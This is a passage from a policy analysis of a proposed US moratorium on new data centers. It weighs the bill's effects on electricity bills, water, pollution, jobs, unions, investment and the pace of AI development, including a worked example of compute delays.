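The data also end before the first high PJM capacity price reached customers in June 2025. The laboratory warns in its slides that the past "may not be a prelude" and gives PJM as the example. In *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices*, Wiser (2025), from the same laboratory, sums up the outlook as "It could go either way".

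There is also some evidence of a local effect. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by the consultancy E3, cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average rise in rates in a group of counties after their first data center arrived. Both findings could be right, since a state's average rate can fall while customers of one utility pay for a new substation.

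National electricity demand is growing after years of little change. The federal Energy Information Administration expects electricity sales in 2027 to be roughly 10 percent higher than in 2023, with the growth concentrated in Texas and the mid-Atlantic, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*. Berkeley Lab estimated in 2024 that data centers used 4.4 percent of the country's electricity in 2023 and would use 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Electricity Affordability and Load Growth* lists storm damage and wildfires among other rising costs, and argues that higher demand makes these pressures worse.

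The sponsors' claim about bills is therefore well supported for PJM since 2025, but only weakly supported as a general rule. Whether it becomes true elsewhere depends mostly on how quickly new power supply is added and who pays for it.

### Water

Many data centers cool themselves by evaporating water, which saves electricity but uses up the water. Berkeley Lab estimated that American data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons on site in all of 2023, less than half of the roughly 39 billion gallons that public water systems supply in a day. The power plants that served data centers consumed roughly twelve times their on-site use.

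Data centers can use a large share of a local water supply. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Residents learned this only after the city gave up a legal fight to keep the figure from a newspaper. Evaporative cooling also needs the most water on hot days, when other demand for water is high. With the bill's quarterly reports, towns would at least know how much water their data centers use.

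Companies can nearly eliminate on-site water use with sealed cooling loops and fans, but these usually use more electricity. That is a good trade in a dry county with a clean power supply, but it may be a bad one where water is plentiful and the extra power comes from coal. A single national limit on water use would apply regardless of these local differences.

### Air pollution and emissions

On-site gas turbines cause the clearest local air problem. They emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI had installed up to 35 turbines without air permits by spring 2025. It argued that temporary units did not need them. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, estimated that the turbines could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The county later issued a permit for 15 turbines. Air tests done for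 the city found no dangerous pollution levels, but they did not measure ozone, the main ingredient of smog.

Even 2,000 tons would be only about 0.03 percent of national nitrogen oxide emissions, but neighbors breathe the pollution where it is most concentrated. Backup generators raise the same concern because most burn diesel. The emergency order that lets PJM call on them in a shortage could put many into use at once, probably on the hottest or coldest days.

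Carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is released, so data centers' effect on the climate depends on their total emissions. Berkeley Lab estimated those emissions at about 61 million metric tons in 2023, nearly all from the electricity data centers bought. That is about 1 percent of American greenhouse gas emissions. If electricity became no cleaner, emissions would be roughly two to three times as high by 2028, based on the lab's projections of electricity demand.

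A single large site can matter even on this scale. A 120 MW data center running entirely on an efficient gas plant would cause about 420,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide emissions a year, about as much as 90,000 cars emit. A 5,000 MW campus like Meta's Hyperion would cause about 40 times as much if it ran at full power on gas. Technology companies are among the largest buyers of wind, solar and nuclear power, which offsets some of the harm. But if they buy power from clean plants that would have been built anyway, other customers have to use more electricity from gas or coal.

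### What a pause would change

Data centers already running would keep using power and water. A pause would prevent most future growth, which accounts for most of the data center cost in PJM. In the December 2025 auction, data centers not yet built accounted for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that PJM's market monitor attributed to data centers, Utility Dive reported. PJM buys capacity in advance, so customers pay for these sites based on forecast demand.

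A pause would still take years to lower the capacity charge, because PJM has already set prices through May 2029. The household in the example would pay most of that $11 until then. The possible saving also shrinks with each data center that opens before the bill becomes law, since those sites would keep using power throughout the pause.

PJM may get part of the same result without a pause. In July 2026 its board backed a plan for new data centers not counted in its latest auction forecast. They would have to bring their own new supply or accept power cuts during shortages, and PJM would stop buying capacity for those that chose the cuts. If federal regulators approve the plan, future data centers would raise the auction price much less, so a pause would do less to hold it down.

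If the moratorium reduced demand for power from plants already ordered, who bore the loss would depend largely on who owned the plants. In PJM, most new plants belong to investors who rely on market prices. They would bear most of the loss, while the surplus of power would lower prices for everyone else. In states where utilities own the plants, customers could have to pay for them. In August 2025, for example, Louisiana regulators let the utility Entergy build three gas plants totaling about 2,260 MW, mainly for Meta's Hyperion campus. Meta's contract runs for 15 years, about half the plants' expected life. If the moratorium stopped Meta from finishing the campus, the amount other customers owed would depend on how much Meta had guaranteed to pay.

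Some of the equipment could go to other uses. By the end of 2025, buyers worldwide had ordered about 110,000 MW of gas turbines, but factories could make only 60,000 to 70,000 MW, according to an industry estimate in the New Jersey report. Fewer data center orders would shorten the wait for utilities replacing old plants.

The environmental effects are also mixed. A pause would prevent new demands on local water and new turbines beside unfinished sites. It would also avoid carbon emissions, unless companies built the same data centers abroad on equally dirty grids. But because the bill bans "upgrading" without exceptions, it could stop owners of existing data centers from replacing evaporative cooling with a system that uses less water, or from fitting pollution controls to their turbines. The sponsors could fix this by adding a one-sentence exception for such upgrades.

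### Narrower remedies

Many members of Congress who want data centers to pay their own way oppose a halt. Siegel (2026), in *Pallone plots data center crackdown*, quotes Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat: "I don't think you can say, 'We're going to just stop everything now.'" Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' leader in the Senate, said that month that his caucus wanted data centers to pay their fair share but had not opposed building them. Three narrower bills would leave construction legal:

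| Bill | Sites covered | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Act, H.R. 9340 | 100 MW or more | State regulators must consider making owners pay for the plants, lines and local equipment they need |
| GRID Savings Act | 150 MW or more | Owners must pay up front for transmission upgrades, under federal rules |
| GRID Act, S. 3852 | 20 MW or more | New sites must get all their power off the grid; existing ones must leave it within ten years |

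H.R. 9340 has come closest to becoming law. Castor sponsors it with Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2026) approved it 52 to 0 in July, and the House passed it 417 to 3 on September 16. The next day Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, blocked a request to pass it in the Senate without a vote, according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026). He then offered his own GRID Savings Act, which Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, blocked. On September 30 a Senate motion to take up the House bill failed with 57 votes in favor and 43 against, short of the 60 needed. Four Democrats voted in favor.

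The dispute was over whether the bill would require anything of data centers. State regulators would have to start considering new rules within a year and finish within two, but they could decline to adopt any. Schumer called the bill "toothless", according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). The Office of Rep. Julie Fedorchak's *Fedorchak Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan Ratepayer Protection Act* overstates the bill's effect by describing it as requiring data centers to cover their full costs.

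This weakness partly reflects the constitutional rule that Congress cannot command state officials. In *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982), the Supreme Court let Congress require state regulators to consider a policy, which is as far as H.R. 9340 goes. Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat's answer to Trump's ratepayer protection pledge* counts 18 states that already have special electricity rates for data centers, typically starting at 50 MW. Supporters can argue that the bill would push other states to follow, while critics can reply that these 18 acted without it.

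Heinrich's bill avoids the constitutional problem by giving the job to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *GRID Savings Act Section-by-Section* explains that owners would also have to put up money to protect other customers if a project failed. This requirement would help with the risk of unused power lines, which a moratorium would increase. But the bill covers only transmission, so it would not affect the capacity prices that have raised bills most clearly in PJM. It would also have little effect in Texas, whose main grid is mostly outside the commission's authority.

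The strictest bill is the U.S. Senate's *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act* (2026), or GRID Act, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal. It would bar new sites from using the grid, even for backup power, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. Existing sites would need a certificate, renewed every year until they left the grid, that they were not raising other customers' rates. Owners could pay credits to offset any increase. The bill exempts data centers that federal agencies own or run.

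Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, told Axios in *Senate data-center costs bill ignites debate over consequences* (2026) that the bill's merit is its simplicity, because a utility cannot shift the cost of a connection it is not allowed to make. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy warned that the bill would stall many projects already in development because lenders would doubt that those projects could get power.

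If data centers left the grid, they would no longer help pay for the network, so the savings that Berkeley Lab found in fast-growing states would disappear. Many owners would turn to gas turbines, which would bring Memphis's problem to more towns. Data centers would also still compete with utilities for turbines and fuel, so households would not be fully protected.

Supporters of a moratorium can also object that none of the three bills would set new limits on a data center's water use or pollution. The GRID Act would make owners disclose their land purchases and use of utilities, which can include water, but disclosure alone would not reduce the harm. A data center could pay for every power line and plant it needs and still strain a town's wells or pollute its air. A halt would at least keep these harms from growing while Congress wrote rules for them.

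On electricity bills alone, however, the remedy that best fits the evidence is Bowring's, which none of the three includes. He wants data centers to contract for their own power plants, and wants PJM to hold a separate auction, with 15-year contracts, for data centers that cannot. Other customers would then stop paying for a shortage that data centers caused, and for capacity that data centers are forecast to need but may never use. He told Utility Dive that under PJM's current rules the technology companies could not keep the promise they made at the White House in March, even if they wanted to.

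## Jobs, investment and the free-market objections

Bowring's plan would help people who pay electricity bills, but Sanders is at least as worried about people who could lose their jobs. The Washington Examiner reported that on the day of the announcement he promised "a moratorium on new data centers until we protect working people". By late 2026 AI was probably reducing employment in some white-collar occupations, mostly because companies were hiring less. A construction halt would do little for workers in those occupations while existing data centers kept running, and many construction workers would quickly lose their jobs.

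### What the job figures show

The simplest way to measure AI's effect on jobs is to count the layoffs that employers blame on it. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers usually lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, separately tallies announced cuts. Employers cited AI for 121,401 of these in the first ten months of 2026, about a fifth of the total, according to *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026). Ocasio-Cortez's figure of 54,000 for 2025 almost certainly comes from the firm's tally.

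These counts depend on the reasons companies give for cutting jobs. An executive may find it easier to blame AI than weak sales, and Kate Fortmueller, who studies media workers at Georgia State University, told Cameron that AI often seems to serve as a "convenient boogey-man". Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May and only 1,265 in October, and changes in AI's abilities can't explain a drop that large. The counts can also be too low, because they miss jobs that companies leave unfilled.

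Unfilled jobs may matter more. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that compared white-collar employment with its pre-pandemic trend. The study found that employment was 1.5 million jobs below that trend, mainly because companies had not hired people. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

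This method finds a gap but can't show what caused it. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The decline began only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have replaced staff with AI, so something else must have caused at least the start of it.

The best evidence that AI is part of the cause comes from young workers. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an August 2026 Stanford University study found employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 percent lower than expected. In a similar 2025 study, economists at the same Stanford lab used payroll records to compare young workers in exposed occupations with other workers at the same companies, which makes the companies' poor performance a less likely explanation.

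Goldman also found that payrolls grew more slowly in industries where more businesses had adopted AI. In June it estimated the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month, which over a year would be less than 0.1 percent of American jobs. In August the bank still described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", but a memo that circulated in late October said they had spread to finance, telecommunications and administrative services, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*.

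Goldman's economists expect much larger losses later, forecasting that AI could displace one in 11 workers (Lichtenberg, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, 2026). The layoffs may not come until a recession, because the economists found that companies have tended to save layoffs from automation for downturns. If they are right, Congress still has time to prepare, which supports the sponsors' call to act early.

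### How a halt might protect a job

The bill would let existing data centers keep running, so an employer could still replace a customer-service agent with a model that runs in one. A quarter of American workplaces already use AI, according to a Census Bureau survey that Goldman cites. To protect jobs, a halt would have to make AI more expensive, delay better AI or lead Congress to pass protections.

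A shortage of computing power would raise prices, but perhaps not enough to stop employers from replacing staff with AI. Suppose an employee costs $60,000 a year and the computing power to do the same work costs $3,000. If a shortage tripled the price of computing power, the employer would still save $51,000 by using AI. Higher prices would protect jobs only where AI was slightly cheaper than an employee. Data center owners would also sell their limited capacity to the customers who paid most, so free chatbots would probably lose capacity before business software that replaces staff.

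Delaying better AI could do more, because it would protect jobs that today's models cannot do. In an analysis for the Peterson Institute for International Economics, which Cameron cites, Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek describe a future in which regulation and public distrust limit the use of AI and keep its effects on workers "manageable". This supports the idea that obstacles can protect jobs, but these obstacles limit how widely people use AI, which a ban on building data centers would affect only indirectly.

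Some companies may also be cutting staff to pay for AI. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that counts layoffs, said in April that the money for those roles was going to AI even if AI was not doing the work. A halt to construction would reduce that pressure at companies that build their own data centers. They might use the savings to hire people, but they could also pay shareholders or rent more computing capacity from other companies.

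The bill does not protect workers during the halt, so employers could lay off as many people as they wanted until Congress passed the policies that condition (B) requires. Congress could pass those policies without stopping construction, so the halt would help white-collar workers mainly as leverage to get them passed.

One of the bill's findings is that Amazon plans to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots. But the New York Times, which reported the plan in October 2025, described them as people Amazon would avoid hiring as it grew. A law against layoffs would not prevent this, which shows how hard it would be to write a policy against displacement.

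### The construction jobs that would stop

Goldman estimates that construction employment tied to data centers has grown by 319,000 jobs since 2022, beyond what the wider construction trend would predict. In June its estimate was 212,000. Both figures come from comparing the kinds of construction most exposed to data centers with construction as a whole, not from counting people on building sites.

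The bill would not eliminate all 319,000 jobs, because some are on data centers it doesn't cover and some workers would find other projects, such as the power plants and transmission lines for which utilities need electricians. But crews from most of the 274 campuses under construction would be looking for those jobs at the same time. The bill offers construction workers no pay or retraining while they wait.

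A halt would also come at a bad time for the labor market. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. Specialty contractors working on nonresidential buildings added 8,800 jobs that month, and makers of metal products, computers and electronics added 6,500. Without those gains, payrolls would have fallen by about 21,300. Data centers don't account for all of those gains, but Ariane Curtis of the research firm Capital Economics called data center work the job market's "one area which continues to be a bright spot".

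Data centers employ few people once they open, as supporters of a halt often point out, and this weakens the case for giving them tax breaks. It matters less to electricians who move from site to site, because a steady supply of new projects can provide work for years. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) recounts that Don Slaiman, of an electricians' union local, argued in the New York Times in August that data centers had created tens of thousands of well-paid careers.

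The industry's own figures are much bigger. Cy McNeill of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told the Washington Examiner that data centers supported 4.7 million jobs and generated $162 billion in tax revenue in 2023. A newer study that the group commissioned from the accounting firm PwC estimates 5.5 million jobs in 2024. Only about 1 million of those are direct jobs, according to *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (Depp, 2026). The rest are at suppliers or depend on what all these workers spend.

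Most of the 5.5 million jobs do not depend on new construction, and the data centers that support them would stay open. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites an estimate that construction could create 4.7 million construction and skilled-trade jobs. This overstates the stakes, because the figure appears to be the industry's total jobs in 2023, not the number that construction would create. McNeill's warning that a halt would eliminate "hundreds of thousands" of well-paid jobs is plausible, given Goldman's estimate.

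### Divided unions

Unions disagree about the bill largely because AI affects their members differently. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) reports that about half a dozen union leaders stood with Sanders in April when he called for a moratorium, but only two explicitly supported a slowdown. The AAUP, which represents university professors, later endorsed the bill.

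| Union or federation | Whom it represents | Position |
|---|---|---|
| National Nurses United | Nurses | Endorses the bill |
| AAUP | University professors | Endorses the bill |
| Association of Flight Attendants | Flight attendants | Wants a slowdown but had not endorsed the bill by June |
| American Federation of Teachers | Nearly 2 million members | Wants safeguards but does not support a moratorium |
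| International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) | About 900,000 members | Opposes any ban on data center construction |
| North America's Building Trades Unions | More than 3 million construction workers | Promotes data center construction |
| AFL-CIO | Nearly 15 million workers in 65 unions | Wants union labor on data centers, and wants companies to pay for their energy and water |

Jamie Brown, a co-president of National Nurses United, said at the April event that hospital executives were using AI to justify unsafe staffing levels, override nurses' judgment and monitor workers. Hospitals could keep doing all of this with existing data centers. Congress has not passed a law on AI in hospitals, which would help nurses more directly than a moratorium on new data centers.

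Construction unions have a more immediate interest. About a third of data center construction uses union labor, according to a contractors' survey that Jacobin cites, compared with about 11 percent union membership in construction overall. In May the IBEW asked its members to lobby Congress against any construction ban and for strong labor standards. The bill would require such standards, including project labor agreements, but only at data centers built after the moratorium.

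The building trades have also allied with technology companies against local opposition to data centers, as Levy (2026) described in *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*. Bomey (2026) reported in October, in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*, that unions including the electricians and plumbers had formed a partnership with OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to fight moratoriums. Union opposition helped defeat data center bills in Illinois and Pennsylvania, according to E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*.

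Supporters of the bill want the construction unions to use their leverage differently. Tech companies need the unions' labor and their help at unfriendly council meetings, so Jacobin suggests they demand job protections and a share of AI profits for everyone. The AAUP rejects what it calls a "false choice" between good union jobs and democratic oversight. In Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), the organizer Stephen Lerner urges the whole labor movement to oppose the industry.

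Electricians who accept these appeals would risk their own work for the sake of office workers and nurses. The sponsors could make the appeals easier to accept by letting projects with union agreements finish, or by paying construction workers during the halt, but the bill does neither. Sean O'Brien's Teamsters have a demand that requires no sacrifice from their own members. They want self-driving trucks and taxis to carry a human safety operator, which would protect drivers' jobs directly without restricting data centers.

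### Lost investment and growth

Free-market critics of the bill first point to the investment that a halt would prevent. Goldman estimates global AI-related investment at more than $1 trillion in 2026. In the United States, annual investment in AI hardware has risen by $697 billion since 2022. That increase equals 2.1 percent of the economy and roughly a tenth of its growth since 2022, before adjusting for inflation.

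The AI boom adds less to growth than the total spending on it, because many of the chips are imported and imports are subtracted from GDP. The buildings cost much less than the equipment inside them. Bloomberg Law reports that private spending on data center construction ran at an annual rate of $50 billion in April, or 2.3 percent of all construction spending. But companies would buy far fewer chips if they had no new buildings to put them in. How far hardware spending fell would depend partly on whether courts treated replacing old servers as "upgrading".

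Depp, who writes for the free-market blog Truth on the Market, argues that voters notice a new building or a higher bill but not the losses from a ban, such as suppliers that never expand and workers who never get trained. In *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums — and Slower Growth*, the economist Allison Schrager accepts that some limits may be prudent but says any such obstacle reduces growth. Both also argue that companies would build elsewhere, which is a strong objection to a state moratorium. Under a national moratorium, companies would have to build in another country, and the Act's ban on hardware exports would limit that too, so less investment would move and more would be prevented than under a state moratorium.

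A moratorium would cut local governments' future tax revenue. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute told Reason in *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026) that Loudoun County, Virginia, has used taxes on data centers to reduce residents' car taxes. The county's existing data centers would keep paying, but a halt would hurt places that had planned their budgets around sites still under construction.

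Boondoggle's *What a Data Center Moratorium Can Buy*, a newsletter post in favor of a pause, calls jobs and revenue the industry's most persuasive argument. It replies that towns have other choices, and that other projects can bring more lasting jobs. This is a good answer for a town deciding how to use a piece of land, but a weaker one for the whole country, because Meta and Amazon would not start building factories if they could not build data centers. Some of the money would eventually reach other businesses through shareholders and lenders, but probably not in time to employ the electricians who would have worked on the data centers.

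Reason also argues that most people already share in the gains, because nearly every American with a retirement account owns stock in companies such as Microsoft and NVIDIA. However, the richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of the stock that households hold. Workers with small retirement accounts could lose far more from a layoff than they gained from rising share prices, which is one reason the sponsors want AI companies to share their wealth.

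Slower growth could also hurt workers in a way that neither side discusses much. If stopping so much investment at once helped cause a recession, companies might make the layoffs that Goldman expects them to save for a downturn, and replace those workers with AI already running in existing data centers. A gradual limit on new construction would carry less of this risk than a halt that began the day the bill became law.

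### Scarce capacity and the companies that own it

A halt would limit the supply of computing power while demand kept growing. McNeill warns that this "risks rationing access to digital services". Depp says a moratorium could become "Big Tech's best moat", because it would protect companies that already own data centers from new competitors. The Cato Institute worries that startups would struggle to get enough computing capacity.

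Singapore's pause on new data centers suggests that a moratorium would raise prices. In 2023, the year after the pause ended, the property firm CBRE reported that less than 2 percent of the city's data center capacity was vacant and that rents were among the highest in the world. Singapore has little land or power to spare, so the pause was not the only cause. But customers there could rent space in neighboring Malaysia, while the Sanders bill would stop new AI data centers across the United States.

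Amazon, Microsoft and Google own much of the computing capacity that other companies rent. In a shortage, they could charge more or keep more of it for their own products. An AI startup would have to accept their terms because neither it nor a new cloud company competing for its business could build a data center.

Supporters can answer that the boom is already concentrating power. No startup can match the four companies that, by Sanders's figure, spend roughly $670 billion a year on data centers. Stopping construction would at least keep their lead in capacity from growing. The companies' trade group also opposes the bill, which suggests its members expect to lose more from a halt than they would gain from higher prices.

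Both arguments could be partly right. The largest companies could lose planned growth and still gain power relative to small ones. A temporary tax on unusually high profits from renting out computing power would address this, but the bill does not include one, and its wealth-sharing condition would lead to payments only after Congress passed another law.

Critics exaggerate the threat to ordinary online services. *Derailing Data Centers Harms More than Just AI* (Huddleston and Gardner, 2026) notes that data centers support credit cards and video streaming as well as AI. The Bloomberg editorial *Data Centers Aren’t the Enemy — They’re the Future* (2026) makes a similar point about health care and finance, and says a nationwide moratorium "would be a historic mistake". But those services would keep running on existing hardware, and companies could still build ordinary data centers without dense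 racks or liquid cooling. The danger would grow over time, because AI companies might outbid ordinary customers for space in existing buildings, and more new server hardware might need the racks and cooling that the bill restricts.

### Stopping a technology before the harm is clear

Some conservatives object to the precedent more than to the immediate cost. The Washington Examiner's *We’ve seen the data center hysterics before* compares the bill's supporters with the protesters who tried to stop the Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire in the 1970s. The protesters failed, and the plant now supplies nearly 8 percent of New England's electricity. But the article argues that their movement eventually won, because the country stopped ordering reactors and lost a clean source of power.

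Protest was only part of the reason. Electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and reactors cost far more than planned. Seabrook's main owner went bankrupt in 1988 because of the plant's cost, which years of delay had increased. The comparison still shows that a pause can do lasting damage to an industry even if construction is later allowed to resume, because investors remember the risk and skilled workers move to other trades.

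Huddleston and Gardner say that banning data centers over electricity prices is like threatening to ban railroads because trains might raise the price of coal. The comparison works well against the bill's electricity argument, because Congress can make data center owners pay for power without stopping them from building. It does not address worries about the technology itself, such as the prospect of AI doing most office work, which railroads did not raise.

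The case for waiting to act on job losses is fairly strong, because the measured losses are still small and Congress can respond after layoffs begin, for instance with longer unemployment benefits. But Goldman's economists found that employment in routine occupations fell sharply in past recessions and did not recover afterward. Benefits can replace some of the lost income, but they can't bring back the jobs. The sponsors could therefore reasonably argue for preparing now, though this mainly supports passing condition (B), with or without a halt.

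### Buildings as the target

In *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up*, Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, argues that none of the sponsors' concerns justifies halting construction. She proposes a more direct remedy for each. Congress could require tests of AI models to make them safer, change how utilities share costs to protect household bills, and use data center investment as a base for local industry to create jobs. She concludes that the sponsors chose a moratorium first and then looked for reasons to support it.

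The order of events gives her some support, because Sanders called for a moratorium in December 2025 and introduced the list of conditions three months later. But a remedy can be good even if its supporters thought of it before working out all the reasons. Her suggestion on jobs is the weakest of her three, because it would help places that want industry but not an accountant or a programmer whom AI had replaced.

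Depp proposes that laws should depend on a business's effects rather than its type. A chemical plant that needs 450 MW can strain the grid as much as a data center with the same demand, so both should pay for the lines and power they require. On this view, water and noise limits should also apply equally to every large user. The Washington Examiner points to South Dakota, which rejected a moratorium and passed a law that makes large data centers cover their own costs and lets local governments block them.

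Depp's rule is persuasive for electricity, water and noise, which any large factory can affect, but less so for jobs. Replacing an employee with software is legal, and economists usually count it as a gain in productivity, so there is no separate "harmful use" for a regulator to ban. Congress could tax the practice, as Khanna has proposed, or give workers a right to bargain over it. Supporters of the halt can argue that it would be easier to enforce than rules on employers, because data centers are large and few enough to inspect, while millions of employers make their own staffing decisions. But being easier to enforce doesn't make the halt an effective way to save jobs.

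Critics also object that the bill would take away the role of states and towns in deciding what gets built, as Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology, told Reason. This would be true during the moratorium, when a town that wanted an AI data center could not have one. Afterward, condition (C) would leave the decision to local communities.

Both sides oppose subsidies for data centers. Reason says the bill would "rightly" ban them, and Depp writes that corporate welfare "deserves no free-market defense". He would repeal any data center tax break not justified under a neutral tax system. Congress could restrict federal subsidies without agreeing on the rest of the bill, although states could still offer their own.

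### Wall Street after the November elections

The elections made investors take opposition to data centers more seriously. J.P. Morgan Asset Management counted 41 local ballot measures on the subject, and voters sided against development in 40 of them. Its strategist Stephanie Aliaga saw the results as, in effect, a vote against the AI build-out. She expected longer negotiations, higher costs and more delays, according to Cameron, but noted that earlier efforts to slow construction had been temporary or had struggled to advance.

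The Sanders bill explains little of this reaction. Aliaga was concerned about resistance to individual projects, which can delay construction whether or not Congress acts. The bill was still in committee, and Reason had predicted in March that Trump would "undoubtedly" veto it. Investors therefore had good reason to think a national halt was unlikely before the next president takes office in 2029, even if Democrats controlled Congress.

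Movements in technology shares that month are poor evidence about the bill because the elections also changed expectations about taxes, spending and other AI laws, any of which could have moved prices. A better test would compare companies that depend on unfinished data centers with companies that mostly rent out finished ones. A serious risk of a national halt should hurt the first group more, and might even help the second by making finished data centers scarcer.

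The November jobs figures cannot settle the question either. The government's survey covers the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, only nine days after the vote. Crews were still working on projects that companies had approved long before, so any effect of the elections on new projects would take months to appear in construction payrolls.

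## Whether a building pause would slow AI, and what AI safety advocates think of it

In March, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced the bill as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity". The bill would not pause AI development directly, because it sets no limit on what companies do with the computers they already have. A developer could start training a stronger model the day after the bill became law.

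The halt could still slow developers by leaving them with less computing power than they would otherwise have. On plausible assumptions, a one-year halt would delay AI by a few months, and a longer one would delay it more. People who fear a catastrophe from AI disagree about whether that delay is desirable and whether this bill is a good way to achieve it.

### From buildings to computing power

The H100 is an older NVIDIA chip that researchers often use as a unit for measuring AI computing power. By January 2026, companies worldwide had bought computing power equal to more than 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Global AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*.

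At that rate, about half of the world's AI computing power is less than seven months old, so the effect of a halt would depend heavily on when it began. If American capacity has followed the worldwide trend, a halt that began in March, when the sponsors announced the bill, would have frozen it at less than half of its present level.

Chips need buildings with enough power and cooling, so a construction halt would soon limit how many new chips American companies could use. Companies might build abroad instead, to the extent the bill's export ban allowed. They might also replace old chips with better ones, if courts decided that this did not count as "upgrading".

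AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a projection from 2025, helps estimate how much growth that second route would preserve. In the forecast, better chips multiply total computing power by 1.35 each year, and more chips multiply it by 1.65. Actual growth has been faster, but if the split is roughly right, swapping in better chips could preserve more than a third of the doublings in computing power.

### Room to grow in existing data centers

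Developers of the most advanced models could also take over computing power that others use now. Epoch AI finds that the leading developers probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, and that this has allowed Anthropic and OpenAI to increase their computing power faster than the world total has grown. Much of the rest belongs to a few companies that rent it out or use it themselves. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

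The leading developers would eventually have no more computing capacity to get from others. Epoch AI expects that they may hold a much larger share of total capacity within a few years even without a halt, and that their growth would then depend on how fast the total grows. A halt would make them reach that limit sooner.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's existing New Carlisle campus, which serves Anthropic, has about as much computing power as 700,000 H100s. It also estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4, the largest known training run when Epoch compiled the figure. If each H100 can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second and a training run achieves 40 percent of that maximum, New Carlisle alone could repeat the Grok 4 run in about three weeks, or complete one nearly five times as large in 100 days.

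But the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a run of that size represents only about one year's growth. Developers continuing the trend would soon need several campuses to train one model.

A company that moves computers from inference to training has less to sell, and some computers that serve users don't have the fast links that the largest training runs need. The lack of fast links has become less of a problem, because much training now consists of having a model attempt problems and rewarding the good attempts, and computers that serve users can generate those attempts.

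Cheaper inference would also free some computers for other uses. Epoch AI reports that the cost of getting a given level of performance from a language model has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest of those rates, a company could serve the same users at the same quality for a ninth of the cost after a year. But part of that drop comes from better chips, which a moratorium might keep companies from installing, and people have used the savings to ask for more and better answers.

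### A worked example

Suppose that American capacity stops growing on the day the bill becomes law. The size of the delay then depends on how much computing power developers can take from other uses and how quickly their methods improve. The example makes these assumptions:

- American AI data centers have 100 units of computing power on that day. The leading developers use 25 units for training and research, and the other 75 serve users or do other companies' work.
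- Without a halt, capacity would grow 3.3 times a year, and the developers would keep their quarter of it.
- Better algorithms triple what developers can achieve with each unit every year, whether or not there is a halt. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months, which is close to this rate.
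- Nobody builds abroad, and no hardware wears out.

Multiplying the growth in hardware by the gain from algorithms gives "effective compute", a rough measure of how much developers can improve the models they train.

| Case | Effective compute after one year | After two years | Delay after one year | Delay after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 9.9 times | 98 times | None | None |
| Halt, developers keep 25 units | 3 times | 9 times | 6 months | 12–13 months |
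| Halt, developers move to 50 units | 6 times | 18 times | Under 3 months | 9 months |
| Halt, 50 units, and owners may swap in better chips | 8.1 times | 33 times | 1 month | 6 months |

Without a halt, developers would have 3.3 times as much hardware after a year and algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9.9 times. With a halt and no extra computers, they would gain only the factor of three from algorithms. They would normally reach that level in a little under six months, so they would end the year about six months behind.

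Taking another 25 units cuts the delay to less than three months. They can double their share only twice, because there are only 100 units. Once they stop taking computers from others, each further year of the halt yields roughly as much progress as six ordinary months, unless they can also swap chips. The moratorium has no end date, so it could eventually cause a long delay.

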